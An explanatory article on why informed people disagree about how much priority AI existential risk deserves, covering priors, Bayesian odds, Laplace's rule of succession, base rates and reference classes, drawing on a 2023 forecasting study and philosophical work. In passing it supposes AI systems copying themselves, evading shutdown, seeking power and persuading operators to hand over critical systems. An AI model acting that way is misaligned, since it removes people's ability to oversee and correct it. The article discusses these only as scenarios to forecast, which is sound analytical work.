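# How habits of reasoning and starting assumptions shape disagreement over the priority of AI risk

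## How two people can agree on values and facts and still rank AI risk differently

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some people who compare the world's problems to decide where money and careers do the most good rank this risk at or near the top. Others who have read the same arguments and care about much the same things rank it far lower. Different values or different knowledge of the technology could explain this, but the two sides may also reason differently once good data run out.

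In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 well-informed people how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After eight weeks of reading and debate in the spring of 2023, the median answer was 20% in one group and 0.12% in the other. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the opposing case does not seem to explain the gap. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100.

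In that study, "existential catastrophe" meant either that humanity goes extinct, or that world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million, in each case for at least a million years starting before 2100. Other studies use different thresholds. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament gave separate estimates for extinction and for a "catastrophe". In Rodriguez and Harris's interview (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, explained that a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the definition alone changed the estimate by a factor of more than five.

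A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions in forecasting tournaments. The best-known record comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of online volunteers led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* recounts how the team won a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, with hundreds of geopolitical questions that looked months to a year ahead. A domain expert is a participant whom the organisers chose for knowledge of the risk in question, such as an AI researcher at a university or company, or a think-tank researcher who studies existential risk in general. In the 2023 study, the sceptical group was nine superforecasters and two domain experts, while the worried group was all domain experts. The organisers picked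 both groups because they disagreed, so 20% and 0.12% show how far apart careful people can be, not what experts or forecasters think on average.

The priority of a risk depends on its probability, what is at stake, and how far extra effort can change the outcome. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on choosing careers that do good, sets out a widely used method in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It multiplies three factors: scale (how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem), solvability (how much of the problem a doubling of effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort already goes into it). For a danger that may never arrive, scale is the probability of the disaster times how bad it would be. In the organisation's rubric, removing a 10% risk of extinction scores the same as ending the threats of nuclear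 war and pandemics together, and removing a 0.1% risk scores the same as curing cancer. 80,000 Hours describes these equivalences as its own judgement calls and says they are partly out of date. Still, anyone who lowers their probability from 20% to 0.12% and holds everything else fixed has to mark AI risk down by a factor of 167. By this rubric, removing the remaining risk would still matter about as much as curing cancer, but the drop is large enough to reorder a list of priorities.

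### Values, facts and a third thing

Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. One counts only the people alive when it happens, while the other also gives full weight to everyone who would have lived over the following thousands or millions of years. They will rank the problem very differently, and learning more about AI would not resolve their disagreement, because it is moral. 80,000 Hours also counts future generations, and invites readers with other values to use the framework with their own definition of scale.

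Now suppose they agree on all that but disagree about what current AI systems can do. One believes the most capable models could already copy themselves onto other computers, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. The other thinks this is nonsense. This is a factual dispute. METR, an organisation that assesses advanced models for dangerous capabilities, can run tests, and a good enough test should change the mind of whichever of them is wrong.

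Two people who agree on values and facts can still disagree about the probability of something that has never happened. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of a die that has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. Asked how confident they are that a star will come up, someone could reasonably say one in six, because only one face certainly has a star. Asked whether a star could come up, they could reasonably say four in six. The first answer reflects what the evidence establishes, and the second reflects what it leaves open. Someone who has to name a single probability must settle somewhere between the two, and the information about the die doesn't determine where. CSET argues that in AI risk, this kind of ignorance outweighs the randomness of an ordinary dice roll.

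In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics and the worried both accepted the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. It may be the claim that AI will end humanity, which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or the claim that humans will go on surviving alongside something smarter than they are. Neither group values human survival less than the other. No test of a present-day model could show which claim ought to carry the burden of proof, since that is a question about how to use evidence.

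The difference here can be called epistemic temperament, meaning a person's standing habits of judging evidence and arguments under uncertainty, as distinct from their moral values and particular factual beliefs. The term fits only if those habits extend beyond AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, published a summary of it, one reader objected that nobody should speak of a general difference in outlook without knowing whether the worried group reasons the same way about other subjects. If those people trust long theoretical arguments only when the topic is AI, that looks like special pleading. Another reader thought the difference might come from the positions being debated. People who predict a break with history need a theory of why it will come, whereas people who predict continuity can point to the record, so the worried side would rely on theory whatever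 its members were like.

Both objections are fair, and there is little evidence against them. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger noted that beliefs about different risks were correlated in the 2022 tournament, which he thought might reflect differing views of how fragile or resilient the world is. The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters did to every possible cause of extinction the tournament covered, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, as a general habit would lead them to do. But the gap was much wider for AI than for any other cause, which a general habit alone does not explain.

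### Priors, odds and a factor of 208

Probability theory offers a way to see how far apart two such people are. A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before they take a particular body of evidence into account. Call the claim H, for instance "AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100", and call the evidence E. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, runs:

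P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. Write the same line for the claim that H is false, divide the first line by the second, and the awkward term P(E) cancels. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), is how many times as probable the evidence E is if the claim H is true as it is if H is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the claim's probability.

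The sceptic who starts at 0.12% has odds of 0.0012 / 0.9988, or about 0.0012. Reaching 20% requires odds of 0.25, which is about 208 times higher. The sceptic therefore needs evidence about 208 times as probable in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that is not. Because no probability can exceed 1, such evidence must have at most about a 1 in 208 chance of appearing if no catastrophe is coming. Weaker evidence can add up to the same shift, but it would take about eight independent findings, each twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming.

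In the table, both people see the same evidence and read it the same way, but one starts at 0.12% and the other at 20%.

| Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Sceptic moves from 0.12% to | Worried person moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (points towards safety) | 0.012% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.24% | 33% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 208 | 20% | 98% |

Each row multiplies both people's odds by the same number, so the worried person's odds remain 208 times the sceptic's in every row. A decent newspaper article or a suggestive experiment might supply evidence with a ratio of 2, which barely changes the sceptic's probability but widens the gap between the two people from about 20 percentage points to about 33. Only very strong evidence brings the percentages together, by driving both towards 0 or both towards 100. Two people can therefore update correctly on everything they read for years and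 still disagree about as much as when they began.

Two people might also read the same evidence differently. A long argument that AI systems will tend to seek power could look to one like evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 and to the other like a clever story with a ratio of 1.1. Sharing the argument then widens the gap between their odds too.

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational people who update by Bayes' theorem must reach identical conclusions if they start from identical priors and have common knowledge of one another's conclusions (each knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on). Under those conditions, the sceptic would have to treat the other group's 20% as evidence that sensible people may have noticed something the sceptic missed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on how groups of well-meaning agents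 go wrong, calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and the theorem also requires each party to regard the others as rational. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that their two groups met neither condition, because they started from different priors and did not trust each other's reasoning enough to update much on each other's opinions. They also concluded that the groups got little new evidence from reading and online discussion.

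### Four habits, and an old idea about temperament

Four habits of judgement recur in the argument over AI. Default scepticism means giving an unprecedented danger a very low probability until strong evidence arrives. The choice of comparison cases is the tendency to draw on some parts of history rather than others, such as the false alarm about computers failing in the year 2000 or the species that died out after humans reached their continents. Trust in long explicit arguments is a readiness to change a probability a lot because of an argument with many steps. Willingness to act on speculative conclusions is a readiness to commit money or a career to a conclusion nobody has yet been able to check.

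These habits affect different parts of the calculation. Default scepticism and the choice of comparison cases affect the prior odds, and trust in arguments affects the likelihood ratio. Willingness to act matters after the two are multiplied. Two people could both arrive at 1%, and one would consider an estimate based on conjecture enough reason to spend money, while the other would want firmer evidence first.

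William James argued in *Pragmatism* (1907) that people bring something of this sort to an argument and seldom admit it. He described the history of philosophy as largely a "clash of human temperaments", and thought a philosopher's temperament "loads the evidence" one way or the other. Since temperament does not count as a respectable reason, the philosopher offers only impersonal ones, and so "the potentest of all our premises is never mentioned". James also observed that people of strong temperament privately regard their opposites as incompetent, however skilled those opposites are in debate, much like the mutual distrust in the 2023 study.

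James sorted thinkers into the tender-minded, who go by principles, and the tough-minded, who go by facts. These labels only partly fit people who are worried about AI and people who are sceptical. James put optimism on the tender side and pessimism on the tough side, but in the AI dispute the people who rely on theory expect the worst. He conceded that his groupings were partly arbitrary, that nobody lives an hour without both facts and principles, and that most people are a moderate mixture. His idea of temperament also includes wishing, since the thinker wants a universe that suits him and believes whatever account supplies one. Epistemic temperament is narrower. It covers habits such as distrusting long arguments, which may be well or badly founded but which, unlike wishes, people can defend with reasons and a track record.

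Epistemic temperament also differs from risk aversion, ideology and personality. Risk aversion is an attitude towards outcomes, so it can make a person give up more to avoid a 1% danger without changing their estimate of 1%. Ideology is a set of political commitments, and *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2026), a study by political psychologists who began with opposing views, found only very small and semi-consistent links between ideology and how people update their beliefs. Personality is broader, since it covers traits such as conscientiousness that affect every part of life, and it may be one of the causes of epistemic temperament. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that their sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which might indicate greater conscientiousness, and some early reviewers of their work guessed that the worried group would score higher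 on openness to experience. Nobody in the study took a personality test, so both ideas are still guesses.

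## Default scepticism about dangers that have never happened

Default scepticism puts the burden of proof on whoever predicts an unprecedented catastrophe. Until they supply strong evidence, the sceptic keeps the probability very low and doesn't have to explain why. Most people treat most warnings this way. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. People would ask what the announcement was based on instead of trying to disprove it.

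AI risk invites the same scepticism, because no one has ever seen a species build something more capable than itself. Whether that scepticism is justified depends on why unprecedented catastrophes deserve a low prior probability.

### The case for starting low

*Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, possibly 300,000, and has lived through ice ages, plagues and an enormous volcanic eruption about 74,000 years ago. If the chance of extinction had been even 1% per century, the chance of surviving 300,000 years would have been about 1 in 12 trillion. The risk must therefore have been far below 1% per century for most of history, and a sceptic sees no reason to assume it has suddenly risen. People worried about AI reply that new machines are exactly the sort of thing that could suddenly raise it.

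Failed predictions of doom are also easy to find. In a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill lists nuclear power, the manure of carthorses, genetically modified crops, bicycles, trains and many modern drugs as things people thought more dangerous than they were. If alarms like these are nearly always false, a new one probably is too, even when nobody can find the mistake in it. But MacAskill calls the examples anecdotes, and wants a study of how often people overreact and underreact to new technology. A list of false alarms leaves out the dangers that nobody raised an alarm about. It also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would survive to record it, so survivors will find that every past prediction of extinction failed, whether the risk was one in a million or one in three. The list is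 still some evidence, because people who feared trains and bicycles also predicted many smaller harms, and most of those didn't happen either.

A third reason for doubt is that anyone can easily invent many scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found that they speculated much as other people do. For example, AI might take over critical systems by persuading their operators, or it might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. The probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios for how humanity ends can't add up to more than 1, so if there are 1,000 of them, their average probability is at most 0.1%, however vivid any one of them is.

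Doubt about each specific story is compatible with confidence in a broader claim, just as a detective with forty suspects can be unsure about each of them and still be sure there was a murder. Worried people need only the broad claim that humans could lose control of systems more capable than themselves, which covers many of the stories. Some scenarios are also less far-fetched than others. Several rich companies are openly trying to build AI that matches people at everything, whereas nobody is trying to bring aliens to Earth.

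It is hard to kill everyone. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across every environment they inhabit, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce, and overwhelm humanity's ability to learn and respond. That difficulty is a good reason to expect people to outlast a volcano, but a weaker reason to expect them to outlast a threat that can make plans and look for survivors. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their sceptical and worried groups disagreed about whether killing all living humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI.

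### Who has to produce the evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) applies default scepticism to one part of the argument about AI, the idea that AI systems able to improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior, and holds that its advocates must offer strong evidence before anyone gives it much credence. Showing that such growth is physically possible, or that nothing we know rules it out, does not meet that standard.

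The growth in question is unusual. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine takes seven and a half months to become twice as intelligent. Little more than ten months later it is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and the curve heads for infinity as the eighteenth month ends. Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth in the same way, and in which the population reached infinity by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about eight billion.

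Thorstad adds four more reasons for doubt. Good ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks hold back the whole process, so speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can make it run at most ten times faster. Energy, money and the size of atoms limit how much computer chips can improve. And exponential increases in computing power had produced at best linear gains at tasks such as chess, protein folding and weather prediction.

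Only the demand for extraordinary evidence is default scepticism. The other four reasons are evidence, and someone with a much higher prior could accept them all and lower their estimate accordingly. Thorstad acknowledges that some advocates of the hypothesis already build falling research productivity into their models and still defend explosive growth. The evidence about what computers could do dates from 2024 or earlier, and some sceptics have since changed their minds as AI advanced.

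A bigger problem is that a catastrophe doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Steady progress could produce the powerful AI that both groups in the 2023 study expected by 2100. A person can therefore accept all of Thorstad's argument and still worry about what those systems will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof in the same place, but for a political reason. They think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Anyone who wants to restrict AI because of a 10% chance of extinction therefore has to justify the 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor find no way to do that. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate from them how often large ones happen. For AI, there are no past cases close enough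 to use and no reliable theory, which leaves forecasters' personal judgement.

A forecaster's track record can't validate that judgement, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with two imaginary forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event 10,000 times its true probability. F is clearly better, but it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing this in their results under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score (the squared gap between the forecast and what happened). This is because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and the penalty for G's mistake on those is tiny. So nobody can tell from a good record on geopolitics whether a superforecaster's 0.38% for AI extinction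 is far too high.

These points undermine the high estimates but do not show that the risk is low. In a comment under the essay, one reader asked whether the problem of uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a prediction about something that has never happened. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high.

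In another reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) argues that putting probabilities on rare or unique events is useful, including for policy. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus and was one of Rosenberg's co-authors. A government that won't estimate the risk still has to restrict AI or leave it alone, and either choice would be a mistake at some level of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best as a rule about when a state may coerce people, which someone could accept while privately putting the risk at 20%.

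### Counting the quiet years

If the dispute is about priors, it would help to have a neutral way of choosing one. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, proposed a method for someone who knows only how many times an event could have happened and how many times it did. His example was the sunrise. Suppose the event has the same unknown chance p in every trial, and that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p is:

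∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

For n + m trials without the event, the same calculation gives 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that m more trials will pass quietly after n have already done so, which is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). The chance of at least one event in the next m trials is the remainder:

P = m / (n + m + 1)

The rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has never happened from the number of trials without it. If each century is a trial, humanity has survived about 3,000 trials, and the rule gives a chance of extinction in the next century of 1 / 3,002, or 0.03%. If the count instead starts in 1946, by which time people had nuclear weapons and electronic computers, and each year is a trial, humanity has survived 80 trials and there are 74 more to 2100. The rule then gives a chance of extinction by 2100 of 74 / 155, or 48%.

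The same rule has produced two answers that differ by a factor of more than a thousand, mainly because they were calculated from different sets of trials, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Counting all 3,000 centuries assumes that the danger now is the same kind that hunter-gatherers faced, while starting in 1946 assumes that everything before then is irrelevant.

Another problem with the 48% is that it is high largely because the rule starts from an absurd value. Before any trials, n is 0, and the rule gives the event a 50% chance of happening in the first one. A person who applied it year by year from 1946 would have put the probability of human extinction at 50% for that year and 91% within ten years. Counting in months would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Eighty years without extinction have since brought the estimate down a long way.

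Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, ran into this problem when estimating the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. His *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) counted from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. After 64 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, people at the workshop using the same rule would have had to give AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years.

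Davidson's remedy is to choose the starting value deliberately. Laplace's rule is equivalent to pretending that one success and one failure had occurred before the count began. Davidson keeps the imaginary success and adds more imaginary failures, so that the first trial has a chance of 1 in N and not 1 in 2. After n real failures the chance for the next trial falls to 1 / (N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is:

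P = m / (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 2 this is Laplace's rule again. To choose N, Davidson looked at comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build, and settled on 100 to 1,000, with a central value of 300. The central value gives a probability of 16 / 379, or 4%, for AGI by 2036. One can also fix the chance of success over, say, the first 20 years and calculate N from that, which makes the result nearly the same whether a trial is a year or a month.

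Counting trials by the growth of research effort or computing power raised the estimate, and a weighted mixture of methods gave about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. This forecast is now badly out of date, and Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI already was. A commenter on a repost of Epoch AI's explanation rejected the whole approach because a "first trial" at AGI isn't clearly defined. But Davidson's conclusion that decades of failure are weak evidence that AGI is far off does not depend on the exact numbers. Anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must therefore have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

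The same is true of extinction. The table uses Davidson's formula with 80 quiet years since 1946 and 74 still to go.

| Chance of extinction assumed for the first year, 1946 | Chance by 2100, after 80 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 48% |
| 1 in 217 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.73% |
| 1 in 61,500 | 0.12% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 0.025% |

The second and fifth rows match the median estimates of the worried and sceptical groups in the 2023 study. Those estimates were for AI alone and came from judgement, so the match only illustrates the size of the gap. The calculations in both rows correctly account for the 80 quiet years, which lower the annual chance from 1 in 217 to 1 in 297 in the second row and from 1 in 61,500 to 1 in 61,580 in the fifth. Nearly all of the difference between 20% and 0.12% comes from the different starting chances.

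### What survival is evidence of

The last row of the table takes its starting value from humanity's whole history. That would be reasonable if the past 300,000 years were informative about the dangers of the next 74. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated what humanity's survival so far implies about the risk of extinction. If that risk is a constant μ each year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Over 200,000 years, an annual risk of 1 in 14,000 would have given humanity roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, and a risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given it a one-in-ten chance. They conclude that the annual natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, which is about 0.1% per century. These bounds cover all natural causes, including those nobody has thought of.

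A record like this could mislead because only survivors can look at it. Perhaps extinction is common and humans were lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this possibility by supposing that a species must pass through some further step, such as acquiring language or science, before it can ask about its own past. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that reached that step would mostly have reached it quickly and would look back on a short history, but humans look back on a long one. When the step is a single chance event, allowing for luck changes the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two.

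The argument breaks down if the step always takes about 200,000 years, since every observer would see a 200,000-year record however dangerous the world was. The three researchers find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these spread through Europe and western Asia. They also checked their limits against the fossil record of mammals and other human species, which people could be here to study whether or not those species had survived, and found no conflict.

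The sceptic's premise about long survival therefore holds for natural dangers, but it doesn't extend to dangers that people have created, because the calculation assumes that the risk has stayed the same or fallen. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". By his estimate, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the highest natural rate the record allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit that this relies far more on speculation. They add that a century ago, the existential risks from nuclear weapons and climate change might have seemed extremely implausible.

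The record since 1946 is too short to replace the longer one. Under the same formula, 80 years of survival rule out only annual extinction risks above about 2.9%, counting a risk as ruled out if it would have made survival less than 10% likely. An annual risk of 2.9%, if it lasted, would bring an 88% chance of extinction by 2100. People who had survived a dangerous era by luck would also have a short record without extinction. For AI far more capable than people, there is no record at all.

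### The odds against a decisive century

A different sceptical argument starts from the length of the future. Bostrom's model of rapidly growing intelligence is part of a wider view, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shares, that the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, will determine the course of the rest of history. If so, this may well be the most influential time there will ever be, and in a post MacAskill examines how likely that is. He counts a time as influential if someone who cares about the very long run could do a lot of good then with a given amount of resources.

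MacAskill supposes that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which gives it an expected future of a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this one is 1 in a million. Restricting the candidates to the first tenth of the future raises it to 1 in 100,000. Raising it further to 1 in 10 would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance provides a ratio of about 3, and the evidence about the future of AI consists mostly of informal arguments.

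MacAskill is also suspicious of the conclusion that we live at the most important moment in history, as one would be of a pack of cards dealt in perfect order. Any other order is equally improbable, but perfect order is easily explained if nobody shuffled the pack. Faulty reasoning could just as easily explain the conclusion about history. The Reformation, the birth of several religions and both world wars must have felt just as decisive to those who lived through them. If people in one century out of a hundred would see equally impressive signs by mistake, the signs have a likelihood ratio of at most 100, and the probability rises to no more than 1 in 1,000. MacAskill's own estimate, after all the arguments, was between 0.1% and 1%.

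Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk and one of the three researchers behind the extinction limits, replied in the comments that the even spread of probability across centuries largely determined the conclusion and was the wrong choice. Ord argued that when a range of possibilities has no clear end, a prior should give less probability to more distant ones. Some of the events that would make a century decisive would also prevent later centuries from being decisive. Humanity can go extinct only once, and if one set of values gained permanent control, people in later centuries could not choose different ones.

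Suppose a decisive event of this kind has the same unknown chance in every century. The rule of succession then puts the chance of one in the next century at 1 / (n + 2) after n centuries without one. Using all 3,000 centuries of human existence gives 0.03%, about 33 times MacAskill's 1 in 100,000. Using only the hundred or so centuries since farming began gives 1%, and using the three since industrialisation began gives 20%. Ord's objection is a good one, but it again raises the question of when to start counting.

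MacAskill later called the first version of the argument "very poorly stated" and restated the prior as 1 in n if civilisation lasts n centuries. The revised article, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020), still concludes that the claim is "quite unlikely to be true", but acknowledges strong arguments that this century is unusually influential.

Even if MacAskill is right that this century is probably not special, it could still be dangerous. If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, no century would stand out, but humanity would more likely than not go extinct within four centuries. His argument instead threatens the case for giving AI risk priority over everything else, which relies on there being a vast future to protect and on people now having an unusual chance to protect it.

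### Which claim is the extraordinary one

Default sceptics often appeal to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior. Under this definition, the maxim follows from Bayes' theorem, so no one has grounds to reject it. But the two sides disagree about which claims have low priors, and the maxim can't settle that.

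Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics in their study relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity improbable. The worried group started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. Humans have often wiped out less intelligent animals, such as the large mammals of most continents, and our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction too. People who start there think the burden of proof falls on the claim that coexistence would be safe.

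Both groups thought such AI was about 90% likely to exist by 2100. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by that probability gives a rough chance of catastrophe if the AI does arrive, about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. The sceptics therefore expected powerful AI but doubted that it would end in disaster so soon. Over the next thousand years, and for a wider set of bad outcomes that included a steep fall in population or in well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's 40%. This suggests that the sceptics' default scepticism was mostly about the speed of change.

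Each side can describe AI in a way that makes its claim sound ordinary. Sceptics can call AI one more technology that people will learn to manage, and those who are worried can call it one more case of a stronger species displacing a weaker one. Which description fits better depends on which past cases AI is compared with, and default scepticism doesn't determine which cases to use.

### Can both starting points be rational?

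William James's 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe* gives a reason to doubt that either the sceptics or the worried are simply making a mistake. James said that people who want knowledge aim both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims can conflict. Someone who believed nothing would avoid every error but also miss every truth. He was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought this showed only Clifford's "private horror of becoming a dupe", and that other people could reasonably worry more about missing something true. He agreed that avoiding error should come first when people can wait for more evidence, as they usually can in science. The worried think AI is a case where waiting may do too much harm.

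James wrote about belief and disbelief, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew develops a similar idea for probabilities in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022). Under the Brier score, a measure of inaccuracy, a person who gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.12% has a penalty of practically zero if it never happens and 0.998 if it does. At 20%, the penalties are 0.04 and 0.64. At 50%, the penalty is 0.25 either way. Before any evidence comes in, the best choice depends on how someone weighs the chance of a low penalty against the risk of a high one. Pettigrew argues that rational people can weigh these differently and so adopt different priors.

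In these terms, the sceptic's low prior is a gamble that does extremely well if the world carries on as usual. The most cautious choice, which minimises the worst possible penalty, is 50%, the same value that made Laplace's rule so alarming. But this approach also gives 50% for the alien landing, and its answer changes if someone splits the question into three outcomes instead of two.

Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can allow more than one rational opinion, and the uniqueness thesis is its denial. Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). He argued that if the evidence really allowed two opposite conclusions, reasoning to one of them would be no better than taking a pill that produced one at random. Miriam Schoenfield replied in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that people have standards for judging evidence which they take to be good guides to the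 truth. Reasoning by those standards therefore seems to them likely to lead to a true belief, while taking the pill does not. They can still accept that someone with other standards is rational.

Schoenfield's picture fits the sceptics and the worried quite well, since each group could state the other's case but trusted its own way of judging it. If White is right, at least one group has a prior that the evidence doesn't support, but we can't tell which from uniqueness alone. If Schoenfield is right, both may be rational, though some priors would still be unreasonable. Davidson, for instance, thought it would be hard to justify a first-year chance of AGI above 1 in 50 or below 1 in 3,000. Nobody has set comparable limits, acceptable to both groups, on the chance of an AI catastrophe.

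## Inside view, outside view and the choice of comparison cases

A forecaster can often get a prior by finding out how similar cases ended. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a course on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a meeting after about a year of good progress, when Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long the team needed to complete a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how long other teams had taken from a similar stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average.

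The team finished about eight years later. The expert already knew the record when he wrote down his own estimate, yet it fell in the same range as everyone else's. Nobody challenged his comparison, but the team dropped the subject and went back to work.

The first answers came from the inside view, which means forecasting from a model of the particular case and its causes. The members based their estimates on what they had written and the obstacles they could foresee. The outside view means forecasting from how similar cases turned out, largely ignoring the details of the case at hand. These similar cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred among them. Here the reference class was other teams writing new curricula, and the base rate of giving up was 40%. The team's own estimates left out the possibility of giving up, because Kahneman had worded his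 first question as if they would finish.

### Where the outside view works

In a 2010 blog post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes two experiments in which people expected to finish tasks earlier than they did. In one, people who planned exactly when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In the other, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked them when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline.

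Large projects tend to promise too much and deliver too little, according to *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article for project managers that draws on a large sample of public and private projects. The article attributes this to the inside view. One remedy is reference class forecasting, in which planners collect the delays or cost overruns of comparable finished projects and apply them to the new one. In the simplest version, the forecast is the average outcome of the earlier projects, as an online chapter called *The outside view* explains. Planners have used the method for Edinburgh's trams and London's Crossrail. In 2005 the American Planning Association advised its members to use it alongside their traditional methods, as quoted in *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

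In all these cases the forecaster has many finished examples, and the next essay or tunnel differs from them no more than they differ from each other. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. A perfect reasoner would still use the details of a particular essay. It makes sense to ignore them only because people who dwell on them tend to become more optimistic without becoming more accurate. Nobody knows whether the same is true of detailed reasoning about machines more capable than people.

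### One event, many reference classes

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Smokers his age and marathon runners his age have different survival rates. Smokers who run marathons would be a better match if there were enough data on them. Each detail the insurer adds makes the comparison group more like the man but also smaller, until the group that matches him in every respect contains only him.

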